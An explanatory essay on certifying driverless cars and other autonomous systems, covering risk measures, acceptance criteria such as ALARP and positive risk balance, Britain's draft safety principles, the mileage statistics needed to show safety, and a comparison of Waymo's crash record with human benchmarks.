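# Measuring the risk of autonomous systems for certification, and what it asks of human overseers

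## What certification requires and which people it relies on

Before a new driverless taxi may carry passengers, a regulator must decide whether to approve it, although nobody has yet been able to measure how often it causes serious harm. The taxi is an autonomous system, a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Crewless ships, delivery drones and some software agents are also autonomous systems. Certification is an authority's formal decision that people may use such a system under stated conditions. Aircraft and railway equipment have been certified for decades, and the procedure works well for machines whose behaviour engineers can write down in advance.

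Autonomous systems are hard to certify. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of American research workshops, described the difficulty as a circle: nobody can deploy these systems at scale without assurance that they are safe, but completing that assurance requires deploying them at scale. One way out is to approve a small deployment, as Spain's traffic authority did in September 2026 when it allowed the developer WeRide, Uber and the fleet operator AVOMO to run autonomous cars on public roads. According to Asianet Newsable's *Uber's Robotaxi Ambitions Gain Momentum With Spain Permit*, they will start with 20 vehicles around Madrid, each with a specialist on board. A fleet that small puts few people at risk, but it also covers too few miles to show how often the cars would cause a death.

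### The basic terms

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. For a driverless car, one hazard is failing to recognise a pedestrian at night. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity, and in its simplest form it is the product of the two, summed over all hazards:

risk = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + …

Here p₁ is the probability, for instance per mile, that hazard 1 leads to harm, and s₁ is how bad that harm is. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car overlooks a pedestrian once every 2 million miles and that one in ten of these misses causes a serious injury. The hazard then causes one serious injury every 20 million miles. If engineers add a radar-triggered brake that prevents three out of four of these injuries, the rate falls to one every 80 million miles. The residual risk is the probability and severity of the harm that remains after all safety measures.

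Multiplying frequency by severity can give the same number for a scraped bumper every day and a death every few decades. Few people would treat these alike, so it helps to keep the two measures separate. SAE, the engineering society behind many vehicle standards, did this in a May 2026 proposal on how to interpret new United Nations rules for driverless cars. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a page on the vehicle regulation site GlobalAutoRegs, summarises the proposal as saying that a performance problem would count as an unreasonable risk only if analysis of its frequency and severity showed an unreasonable risk within the car's declared operating domain. This test is somewhat circular, because somebody must still judge what is unreasonable.

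The operating domain is the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is approved to work. In December 2025 China's industry ministry approved two electric car models that drive themselves part of the time. People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving* gives the limits as 80 km/h on designated highways and urban expressways in Beijing, and 50 km/h in congested traffic in Chongqing. A risk estimate applies only to a particular domain, so a crash rate from a Beijing expressway can't be used to estimate the risk on a narrow street full of schoolchildren.

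A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. The usual example is the neural network in a driverless car that labels objects in camera images as pedestrians, cyclists or lorries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A car's safety case might include the claim that it turns left safely across oncoming traffic, supported by simulations, track tests and road miles. The Madrid permit is an example of certification, with a named authority, a named vehicle and a set of conditions.

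### Certifying machines and licensing people

A car manufacturer, for example, specifies what the brakes must do, such as stopping the car from a given speed within a given distance, on wet and dry roads, loaded and empty. Engineers break this down into requirements for the pedal, the hydraulics and the software that keeps the wheels from locking. Each requirement gets a test, and a written record links the two, so that an inspector can pick any requirement and find its test, or pick a piece of the software and find the requirement behind it. Engineers call this traceability. Once the design has passed, the evidence applies to every car the factory builds to it, because the brakes are the same.

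Nothing in that file covers when to brake. The system relies on a licensed person for that decision, and a different authority is often responsible for that person. *Automated Driving Systems 2.0 Best Practices for State Legislatures*, guidance from the US federal road safety agency NHTSA, assigns vehicles and their equipment to the agency and human drivers to the states. Aviation makes a similar distinction. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues for the standards body ASTM, uses "design assurance" for safety that comes from how a manufacturer designs and builds an aircraft, and "operational safety assurance" for safety that comes from procedures for operational decisions and from training people to follow them.

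The division of labour works because the person fills in what the specification leaves out. A driving examiner does not check whether the candidate would notice a wheel coming off or wants to survive the journey, because examiners take such things for granted in any adult. People also compensate for gaps in the rules. Blanks and colleagues point out that under US regulations only the pilot in command may depart from the rules in an in-flight emergency, and that the pilot must be able to explain the decision.

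An autonomous system takes over the driver's job, so someone now has to specify and test the abilities that a licensed human driver was assumed to have. Blanks and colleagues conclude that parts of operational assurance will have to blend into design assurance, and their examples show how awkward this is. An airline pilot, for instance, must have demonstrated a minimum sharpness of vision within the past six months, but they leave open what the equivalent would be for a system that does not use human sight. For emergencies, they suggest that an operator might write the permitted departures from the rules in advance and have the regulator approve them as procedures, though this would help only with emergencies that someone has anticipated.

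It is also unclear who is responsible for the translation. NHTSA expected the split between federal and state duties to stay largely unchanged for automated cars. But if the software is the driver, what the states used to examine is now part of the equipment that NHTSA regulates.

### Why a learned component breaks the procedure

Writing the missing rules for driving would be a large but ordinary engineering task if the software were ordinary. The certification procedure fails for the learned component, first because nobody can fully specify a requirement such as "recognise pedestrians". No engineer can state in pixel values what separates a person from a poster of a person, or what a man carrying a door has in common with a child in a costume. Developers instead supply labelled pictures, and the network learns its behaviour from them, so an inspector cannot trace any single number inside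 the network to a requirement. Topcu and colleagues called the lack of clear, usable requirements a significant bottleneck, and thought it unclear even how to establish the specifications for certifying an autonomous system.

Testing is also difficult because the inputs are open-ended. A brake test varies a few quantities and the results change smoothly, so brakes that hold at 50 and 70 km/h will almost certainly hold at 60. Images can vary in far more ways, and a neural network may label two nearly identical ones differently. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, a number with about 24,000 digits, so testers can only sample. Topcu and colleagues thought that engineers might formally prove properties of a system's control module, but that verification of a neural network for perception would necessarily be statistical. The statistical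 result holds for scenes like those in the sample, but no amount of testing on that sample can show whether next winter's streets will be like them.

Suppose the car is slow to recognise people in wheelchairs, so the developer retrains the network on more pictures of wheelchairs. In a program made of written rules, an engineer would correct the faulty rule, find the requirements that depend on it and repeat the tests for those requirements. Retraining can change numbers throughout the network and may make the car worse with cyclists, so the old test results may not apply to the new network. *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems*, an opinion piece in the aviation magazine Vertical, observes that software need never repeat a mistake once engineers have fixed it, but that aviation benefits only if someone can certify the corrected version efficiently. Topcu and colleagues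 would replace the sequence of design, verification and deployment with provisional verification, followed by repeated checks on whether its assumptions still hold.

A partial remedy is to surround the learned component with conventional software that checks its outputs. For example, a rule could stop the car whenever the radar detects something solid within braking distance, whatever label the network has given it. The rule has a specification, and an inspector can trace it. Topcu and colleagues recommend such designs. But a rule strict enough to catch every error would also stop the car for drifting plastic bags, and stopping without cause on a fast road is itself dangerous. If engineers loosen the rule to avoid these stops, safety depends on the network again.

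Aviation's standards writers faced the same difficulty. Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety* reported that a joint committee of SAE and Eurocae, a European aviation standards body, had concluded that existing standards offered no clear pathway for certifying neural networks. The committee had more than 500 members and was then aiming to have a method ready by autumn 2022.

The responsible UN forum adopted rules for driverless cars in June 2026. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. UN News (2026) reports that auditors must examine the manufacturer's safety management over the system's whole life, and that virtual test tools must meet their own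 credibility criteria. The rules set the standard of a competent and careful human driver, but the law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft prescribed no single clear-cut measure of performance. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but cautioned that they do not definitively validate the technology.

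A safety case seems a sensible way to certify a machine that nobody can fully specify. But the manufacturer has to persuade someone that the machine is safe, and the approval is only as reliable as that person's judgement. A pass/fail test relies less on judgement, because the inspector reads a result such as a stopping distance off an instrument.

### Uncertainty about chance and uncertainty about the model

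The person has to judge a risk that is uncertain in two different ways, one of which is chance. Even if everyone knew that the car's true rate was one serious injury in 20 million miles, nobody could say how many would occur in the next 20 million. If injuries occur independently, the probability is about 37% for none, 37% for exactly one, and 26% for two or more. A clean record over that distance is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since a car with this rate would achieve it more than a third of the time. A clean record over more miles would be stronger evidence.

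The other uncertainty is whether the risk model is right, including both its list of hazards and the assumptions used to turn evidence into a rate. Conventional hazard analysis assumes that engineers can list everything that might go wrong and that the list will stay the same for the life of the machine. Both assumptions may fail when a machine operates on open streets and its neural network is retrained. If the test miles were all in dry weather, driving ten times as many dry miles will narrow the estimate for dry weather but won't reduce the uncertainty about snow.

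A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Say the model gives one serious injury in 100 million miles. Allow a 1% chance that the model has missed something, in which case the true rate is one in 100,000. The expected rate is

0.99 × (1/100,000,000) + 0.01 × (1/100,000) ≈ 1/9,100,000

or about eleven times the model's own figure. The figures are invented, but any case with a small chance of a large error has this shape. Roughly nine-tenths of the expected harm here comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, and halving the model's figure with better cameras would lower the total by less than 5%. Nobody can derive the 1% from the test miles, because the doubt is about what those miles represent. Somebody has to judge it.

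### The people behind an approval

A human overseer is any person whose judgement the approval relies on. Three kinds recur, and they make very different decisions.

The approving official accepts the residual risk on behalf of an authority or organisation. In the Royal Navy, for example, a duty holder does this. *Risk acceptance*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, treats this acceptance as a condition of approving operation. Some regimes give the official a clear test, such as the British one that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Elsewhere, the centre notes, the justification may have to be more ad hoc. The official works from documents before the system enters use, has to weigh any remaining doubts about the risk model, and can refuse approval, ask for more evidence or narrow the operating domain.

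The supervisor watches the system while it works and decides, often within seconds, whether to intervene. The specialist in each Madrid car has this job. The driver in the Chinese approvals is a borderline case. People's Daily reports that he may look away from the road briefly but may not close his eyes for long or leave his seat, and that he must take over at once when the car signals him to. *Unsettled Topics in the General Aviation Autonomy Landscape* (2022), an SAE report on small aircraft, describes the equivalent task as too demanding for a pilot, because he suddenly has to fly an aircraft that has already failed, often without understanding the situation well.

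A remote assistant answers the system's requests for help from another location, often for many systems at once. A driverless taxi stuck behind a parked van might request permission to cross the centre line. The assistant decides that question, usually from camera images, and moves on to the next car. Blanks and colleagues foresee the same arrangement in aviation, with one person overseeing many aircraft and handling only what the automation cannot. But if a car's network fails to recognise a pedestrian and registers no difficulty, the car sends no request and the assistant never learns of the danger.

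An official who doubts the network may approve the car anyway because a specialist sits in it. The official must then judge whether the specialist is competent, which the old procedure would have settled by requiring a licence. Topcu and colleagues expected that human operators would still need licences of some kind, even with well-assured systems. But driver and pilot licences test the ability to drive and fly, which is different from the ability to watch a machine that rarely errs. In the United States, federal guidance is still at an early stage. NHTSA opened a consultation in July 2026 that lists remote assistance and operational oversight as a possible chapter, and GlobalAutoRegs gives the closing date for comments as July 2027.

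The tasks of certification come in roughly the following order, though a poor result at any point can send the applicant back to an earlier one:

1. Decide what level of safety the applicant must show.
2. Estimate the risk, from the operating record if there is one and by other means if there is not.
3. Review the safety case and decide whether to approve the system, and for which operating domain.
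4. Check whether human overseers can supply the safety that the evidence does not show.
5. Settle who accepts the residual risk and who answers for harm.
6. Monitor the system in use, and restrict or withdraw the approval if the evidence turns.

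## Deciding what level of safety must be shown

An acceptance criterion is the level of safety that an applicant must show before approval. Five criteria are in common use: a fixed failure rate, risk as low as reasonably practicable, absence of unreasonable risk, less harm than human operators cause, and conduct that matches that of a careful and competent human driver. A vehicle can meet one criterion and fail another because each depends on a different measurement.

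### A fixed failure rate

The best-known fixed rate comes from aviation. Under American and European guidance for large aircraft, each catastrophic failure, roughly one that would destroy the aircraft, may have a probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators reached this figure by a rough calculation. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system faults caused around a tenth of them. New designs were to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance among them.

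Engineers check a failure rate of one in a billion hours by measuring how often components fail and combining those rates. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to fly a billion hours. If an aircraft has three independent hydraulic circuits and can fly on any one of them, and each circuit fails once in 1,000 hours, the probability of losing all three in the same hour is (1/1,000)³, or one in a billion.

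A fixed limit on the failure rate is the same for every applicant, and engineers can calculate a design's rate before the first flight. But the calculation assumes that parts break independently and at known rates. A neural network can overlook a pedestrian without any part breaking, and three copies of it would overlook the same pedestrian. Koopman and Widen (2024) add in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that a fleet whose cars all run the same software can fail all at once, for example after a defective update or when a power cut puts out the traffic lights.

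It is also unclear which aviation figure a car should meet, because "the aviation standard" could mean either of two. Aviation's allowance for all system faults together is one accident in 10 million hours, which is 300 million miles at 30 miles per hour. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a lawyer, put the American road record at about one death per 74 million miles, so a car that met this allowance would be about four times as safe as American drivers. If the regulator instead applied the figure of one in a billion hours to the whole car, the car would have to be about 400 times as safe. Both comparisons are crude because they compare accidents with deaths.

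### As low as reasonably practicable, and absence of unreasonable risk

Britain usually requires industrial risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The applicant must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. Applying this test therefore requires measuring the cost and effect of each precaution the applicant has left out.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a second radar costs £500 per car and prevents one serious injury for every 2,000 cars over their lifetime. That is £1 million per injury prevented. If the regulator values preventing a serious injury at £300,000, the radar costs more than three times its benefit, and somebody has to decide whether this is grossly disproportionate. If the price falls to £100, the cost per injury prevented is £200,000, and the applicant must fit the radar. ALARP therefore becomes more demanding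 as technology gets cheaper, unlike a fixed rate. But unless the regulator also sets a maximum acceptable risk, a dangerous car can pass if every further improvement is very expensive. The estimate of the radar's effect also comes from a risk model that may be wrong.

Absence of unreasonable risk is the main criterion in the United States and the European Union, according to Koopman and Widen, and the new UN rules use it too. The American version weighs the usefulness of the product, people's exposure to the hazard, the severity and likelihood of harm, the state of the art, and whether a safer design is available, but it sets no threshold. NHTSA mostly applies the criterion to particular features, through recalls after the cars are on the road. Tesla, for instance, had to recall cars that rolled through stop signs. A regulator can act on a fault like this without waiting for crash-rate data.

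The vagueness makes it hard for an applicant to know in advance what to show. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a summary of 80 responses to a British call for evidence, records the complaint that "absence of unreasonable risk" may be too vague to apply. Koopman and Widen think that the American and British criteria differ less in practice than they seem to, since both usually depend on whether someone should have reduced a particular risk further. Neither criterion yields an overall rate of harm, so a car with no defect that anyone could reasonably correct might still injure more people than human drivers do.

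### Comparison with human drivers

Positive risk balance requires a system to cause less harm than human operators would. A German government ethics commission adopted it in 2017, and the German car industry has used it since. It is easy to explain and concerns what most people care about, the number of people hurt. To apply it, the regulator needs the rates of harm for the fleet and for human drivers in comparable conditions.

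The human rate is hard to establish because national figures include drunk drivers, snow, country roads and old cars without modern safety equipment, while a driverless taxi may be a new car that operates only in a city in fair weather. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A fleet could therefore appear several times safer than human drivers just because of where it operates.

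Differences in equipment can make a comparison misleading in the same way. Suppose average traffic causes 100 injuries over some distance, while a new car with automatic emergency braking causes 70 when a person drives it and 90 when it drives itself. Its maker can truthfully claim a 10% improvement on average traffic, although switching the automation on raises injuries by more than a quarter. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis of one driver-assistance feature in which early users' estimated crash rate, after adjustment, was 11% higher with the feature on than off. The cars still did much better than the national fleet.

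Researchers also disagree on how large the improvement must be. Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation popularised the view that autonomous cars need only be 10% better than human drivers to be deployed. Koopman and Widen counter with a finding by Liu and colleagues that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as a human driver, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement.

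The careful and competent driver is a standard of conduct. Assessors put the vehicle in a situation, such as a ball rolling out between parked cars, and compare what it does with what a good driver would do. They can do this on a test track before the vehicle carries passengers, and again from recordings after a crash. The standard excludes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is above the level of the average driver. But someone has to define a good driver. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining one as a person skilled enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

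A behavioural test does not measure how often a system causes harm. A car might brake correctly for a ball in the road in every trial and still, once in millions of miles, do something no sober person would do. Assessors cannot assume the car has ordinary good sense, as driving examiners do with human candidates.

### When total harm falls and pedestrian harm rises

A positive risk balance can also conceal who is harmed. Take a fleet and a group of human drivers with the following invented numbers of serious injuries, each over 100 million miles:

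| | Human drivers | Fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupants | 80 | 20 | −75% |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 30 | +50% |
| Total | 100 | 50 | −50% |

The fleet easily passes on total injuries, since it spares 60 occupants and injures 10 more pedestrians. If all injuries count equally and nothing else matters, the regulator should approve it. The objection is that the pedestrians gain nothing from the ride and did not agree to the exchange, which Koopman and Widen call risk transfer. A 2020 European Commission ethics report recommends that no category of road user face more harm, even if total harm falls.

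Under the other criteria, the answer depends on facts that aren't in the table. If the 30 pedestrian injuries share a cause that a cheap sensor would remove, the fleet fails on ALARP and probably on unreasonable risk. If the fleet hits people on crossings, it isn't driving carefully and competently, but it may be driving that way if most of the pedestrians stepped out too late for any driver to stop.

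The benchmark may also be wrong. Suppose the fleet works only in city centres, where human drivers would injure 40 pedestrians over the same distance. The fleet's 30 injuries would then be a quarter fewer, and there would be no transfer. A regulator who wants to protect each group therefore needs a human benchmark for each group in the same operating domain. The regulator also needs data from more miles, because each group has fewer injuries than the total and chance affects small numbers more.

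Even a genuine transfer doesn't settle whether a regulator should refuse approval. Suppose the fleet would drive 100 million miles a year, and within a year its developer could halve pedestrian injuries to 15, bringing the total to 35. If the developer would do this anyway, making the fleet wait adds 50 injuries to the total and doesn't reduce it in later years. If the developer would fix the fault only under threat of refusal, the wait still adds 50 injuries in the first year but prevents 15 in every later year, so it takes a little more than three years to offset the added injuries. A regulator could also reject the whole calculation, on the ground that pedestrians have a claim against being put at greater risk for the benefit of others. The disagreement is therefore partly about how developers respond to pressure and partly about ethics, and better crash statistics would resolve only some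 of it.

### Several criteria at once

Koopman and Widen conclude that positive risk balance is necessary but insufficient. Their acceptable vehicle would have to satisfy all of the following:

- a positive risk balance against human drivers in like conditions and with like equipment;
- no net transfer of risk onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups;
- almost no negligent driving, together with competence in avoiding other people's mistakes;
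- conformity with the industry's own safety standards;
- no unreasonable risk, or risk as low as reasonably practicable, for each behaviour separately;
- attention to ethics and equity, including openness about crashes and not leaving a human test driver to take the blame for the system.

Much of their case relies on examples in which a good total hides something few people would accept. In one, deaths halve but every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, driverless taxis are in twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers, and the driver behind gets the blame each time. They therefore want regulators to count all crashes as well as those that are the vehicle's fault. On negligence, they point to how courts treat people: "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide." Courts judge the particular act, so a driver who runs a red light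 cannot use a low crash rate as a defence.

Nobody can confirm a fall in deaths until a fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles, so a regulator who relies on that measure alone has no evidence at the time of approval. Standards and behavioural tests can supply evidence earlier, although it is less direct.

One objection to adding criteria is that each one could delay a vehicle that would have saved lives. Suppose that each of six criteria has a 10% chance of wrongly delaying a good system. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one delays it is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. In reality the errors would overlap, so the figure would be lower, but still well above 10%. Kalra and Groves argue on similar grounds against holding back good systems until they are perfect, and Koopman and Widen concede that avoiding risk transfer may limit the technology's safety benefit.

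The reply is persuasive when the net gain is known, as it is in the table above. For a new system it usually isn't, and then the lives lost by waiting are as speculative as the lives saved by deploying. Koopman and Widen point to the pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018, after far fewer miles than human drivers average per death. One death is little evidence about a rate, but it shows that early deployment can have victims too. Early failures can also cause delay, as when the driverless taxi company Cruise suspended its activities after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. It seems sensible to require before approval only the criteria that can be checked by then, and to check the rest against the operating record. Some respondents to the British call for evidence proposed roughly this division, judging whether the engineering is good first and comparing the system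 with human drivers later.

### Britain's draft principles

Britain has gone furthest in writing the behavioural standard into an approval procedure. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles, which the transport secretary must consider when authorising a vehicle. The statement must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that the roads are safer than they would be without these vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper published in June, contains a draft. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the next steps are an analysis of the responses and then a vote in Parliament. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated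 vehicles*, Lightwood (2026) told Parliament on the government's behalf that it would receive the final statement in 2027.

Under the ten draft principles, a vehicle should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to road and weather conditions, and behave predictably. It should improve road safety for all, interact safely with other road users and the emergency services, and drive itself only within the limits of its design. Its designers should take account of the territory where it will operate. Any comparison with human drivers should use sober, attentive, law-abiding British drivers in similar places. If the data can be found, this last requirement would remove much of the benchmark problem described above.

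The Department considered a numerical target, such as a percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it. British deployments are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target. Safety varies between types of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably. Collision counts would also come too late to inform the decision to authorise a vehicle. The Department also rejected a standard higher than "careful and competent", because nobody has defined one and because requirements stricter than the UN's would delay deployment and its benefits.

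The Department for Transport relies on an inference instead of a numerical safety level. It considers that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and road safety will improve. This is plausible for the errors that people make, but much less certain for errors peculiar to machines. Some respondents had warned that automated vehicles might be consistently wrong in certain situations.

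The sixth principle bears on risk transfer because it includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". In the worked example, pedestrian injuries rise by half while occupant injuries fall by three-quarters. The rise is disproportionate compared with what happens to occupants, but a developer could answer that it is proportionate to the benefit, since six people are spared for each additional person hurt. The Department is stricter in its commentary than in its draft, stating that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. If the final statement used those words, the fleet would fail. There was support for a strong version, as 85% of those who answered the question in the Department for Transport call for evidence wanted a principle on equality and fairness.

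techUK, which represents technology companies, backs the standard, the narrow scope and the choice of behaviours over numerical targets. It wants the principles applied flexibly and in context, with more guidance on how. Lawyers have objected from two directions. Clinch and Chamberlayne, of the law firm Stewarts, find the wording weak. They would have vehicles take active steps to minimise risk, where the draft has them "seek" to, and they think that being "considerate around" vulnerable people falls short of careful and competent driving. They also object that the draft omits cyber resilience, data collection and monitoring. The Department's answer is that other parts of the regulatory framework will cover these.

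In *Automated vehicles* (2025), written before the draft existed, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) feared principles open to a range of interpretations and asked for injuries per mile as the central measure. Its preferred standard, "overall, safer than the average human driver", looks lower than the government's "careful and competent" standard, because the average includes drunk drivers. But anyone with casualty figures could check APIL's standard, which they can't do with the government's. APIL also supports a fairness principle, but insists that other criteria must not distract from the injury rate. The fleet in the example would pass on that rate alone.

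The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation, a professional body, likewise wants more than parity with good drivers. It asks for a measurable reduction in deaths and serious injuries and for explicit priority for pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users (CIHT, 2026). The Department's reasons for refusing to set a number are strong at authorisation, when there is hardly any British record to measure, but weaker once a fleet has been on the road for several years. Because the Act's second aim, safer roads than there would otherwise have been, concerns casualties, the government will eventually need a casualty rate and a human benchmark to show whether it has met that aim.

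## Estimating risk from the operating record

The simplest way to estimate a casualty rate is to operate the system, count the harm and divide by the miles, hours or tasks. For minor crashes this works within months. But deaths are so rare that a fleet can go for years without one and still be more dangerous than human drivers. An assessor therefore needs to know how long a record without deaths must be before it is good evidence of safety.

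### How many miles without a death

Suppose that a car has probability p of causing a death in any one mile, and that each mile is independent of the others. The chance of n miles in a row without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the assessor needs a clean record so long that a car with rate p would achieve it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which for small p gives n ≥ ln 20 / p ≈ 3/p

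American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which makes n about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 10,000 miles a year, would need 275 years. Kalra and Paddock (2016), whose RAND report *Driving to Safety* made this calculation well known, concluded that autonomous vehicles would need to drive millions or even billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability, and that developers would need other ways to test them.

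For aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, the formula gives 3 billion failure-free hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, drew attention to this problem in 1993. Zhao, Salako and colleagues trace the term "ultra-high reliability" to that work in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). The term refers to requirements so strict that no feasible amount of failure-free testing could give enough confidence by itself.

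The 95% means that a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. It does not mean that the car is 95% likely to be safer than human drivers, because that probability also depends on how plausible this was before the test. The 275-million-mile figure assumes no deaths. After one death, the same claim requires about 4.7/p miles, or 435 million.

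Estimating the rate of more frequent events takes far less driving. Automotive Fleet's *New testing methods urged for self driving cars* quotes Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. This is right for deaths, since a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have about a 90% chance of driving that far without one, but it is too pessimistic for crashes of all kinds. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bishop read from RAND's own graph that a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that the cars would have to encounter the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers.

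### Combining test miles with prior belief

An assessor usually has some evidence about a system's risk before seeing the test data. For example, engineers may have verified a simple emergency-stop system that backs up the neural network, which is a reason to expect few deaths. Bayesian inference can combine this prior belief with the test miles, but it normally requires a probability for every possible death rate. Nobody has grounds for choosing all of those probabilities, and when the data contain few or no deaths, the invented ones can determine the result.

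Zhao and colleagues developed a method, conservative Bayesian inference, that in its basic form needs only three numbers:

- a goal, ε, which is the death rate the developer aimed for (in their example, a hundredth of the human rate, or one death in about 9.2 billion miles);
- the probability, θ, that the car already meets this goal before road testing;
- a floor below which no car's rate could fall, because a tyre can burst however good the software is (in their example, one death in 10¹⁵ miles).

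Infinitely many sets of beliefs fit these three numbers. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the car, so the result holds for all the others. After a clean record, the worst case is the belief that the car either just meets its goal, with probability θ, or is very slightly worse than the human rate p.

The required mileage then follows from the odds. With θ at 90%, the odds that the car meets its goal start at 9 to 1. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the clean miles must multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. The good car is e^((p − ε)n) times as likely as the bad one to drive n clean miles, and this factor reaches 2.1 at 69 million miles. With θ at 10%, the factor must reach 171, which takes 476 million miles.

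| Belief beforehand that the car is 100 times as safe as human drivers | Miles without a death needed to claim it is at least as safe as they are |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |
| RAND's method, which uses no prior belief | 275 million |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10%, 90% and RAND, and the others follow from the same formula. An assessor who is 95% sure beforehand needs no road miles, and for one who is 90% sure, the driving adds only five percentage points. Most of the final confidence therefore comes from the prior belief. Zhao and colleagues would estimate that belief from the fraction of similarly verified systems that turned out to be free of safety faults, then lower it somewhat for prudence. An earlier version of the work, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao,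 Robu and colleagues, 2019), concedes that nobody yet knows how to justify beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from these cars. The method also cannot support a claim that the car is better than its goal, however many clean miles it drives.

A death greatly increases the required mileage. Zhao and colleagues calculate that after 43 deaths, an assessor with a 90% prior belief would need 78.9 billion miles to claim a rate 20% below the human one, while RAND's method gives 4.97 billion. The two figures support different claims. A record of 43 deaths in 4.97 billion miles is an observed rate 20% below the human one, which is roughly enough to show that the cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. The larger mileage is needed to show that their true rate is at least 20% lower.

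The assumed floor also starts to matter after a death, so anyone who uses the method then must defend a number that made almost no difference before. The worst case after a death is that a car meeting its goal is almost perfect. Such a car would almost never have caused the death, so the death is strong evidence for the bad car. For an assessor with a 90% prior belief and a fleet that has driven 271 million miles without a death, the method guarantees more than 99% confidence that the fleet is no deadlier than human drivers. With one death, the guaranteed confidence falls to almost zero. It would be about 63% if the assessor had assumed that no car could be better than the goal.

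### Waymo's record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, publishes the number of miles its taxis drive with nobody in the driver's seat. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, made one of the first comparisons with human drivers from such miles, when there were 7.1 million of them. By the end of June 2026 Waymo had counted 271.3 million, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its percentages and differences correspond to the following numbers of crashes over that distance:

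| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury in a cyclist crash | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Injury in a motorcycle crash | 8 | 43 | 82% |

Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all fare better around Waymo's vehicles than around human drivers, so these figures show no sign of risk transfer. The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes, where Waymo had 88 with injuries against a benchmark of 169.

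The headline result is based on only three serious crashes. Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals with a standard method for small counts, which gives a range of 0.6 to 8.8 for a count of 3, or 85% to 99% fewer than 58. The interval is much wider for a single city. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but its benchmark there implies only about two such crashes, and a fleet no better than human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none. Waymo also relies on police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time, so a late report could raise the count to four.

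Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and official mileage for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis use, and leaves out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Counting crashes would halve the human rate in this example and make Waymo look twice as bad by comparison.

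Waymo also weights each part of a city by how much its cars drive there, since crashes are more frequent in dense districts. The resulting benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco therefore accounts for more than half of the benchmark's injury crashes but 30% of the miles. Even if the San Francisco benchmark were double the true rate, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 75%.

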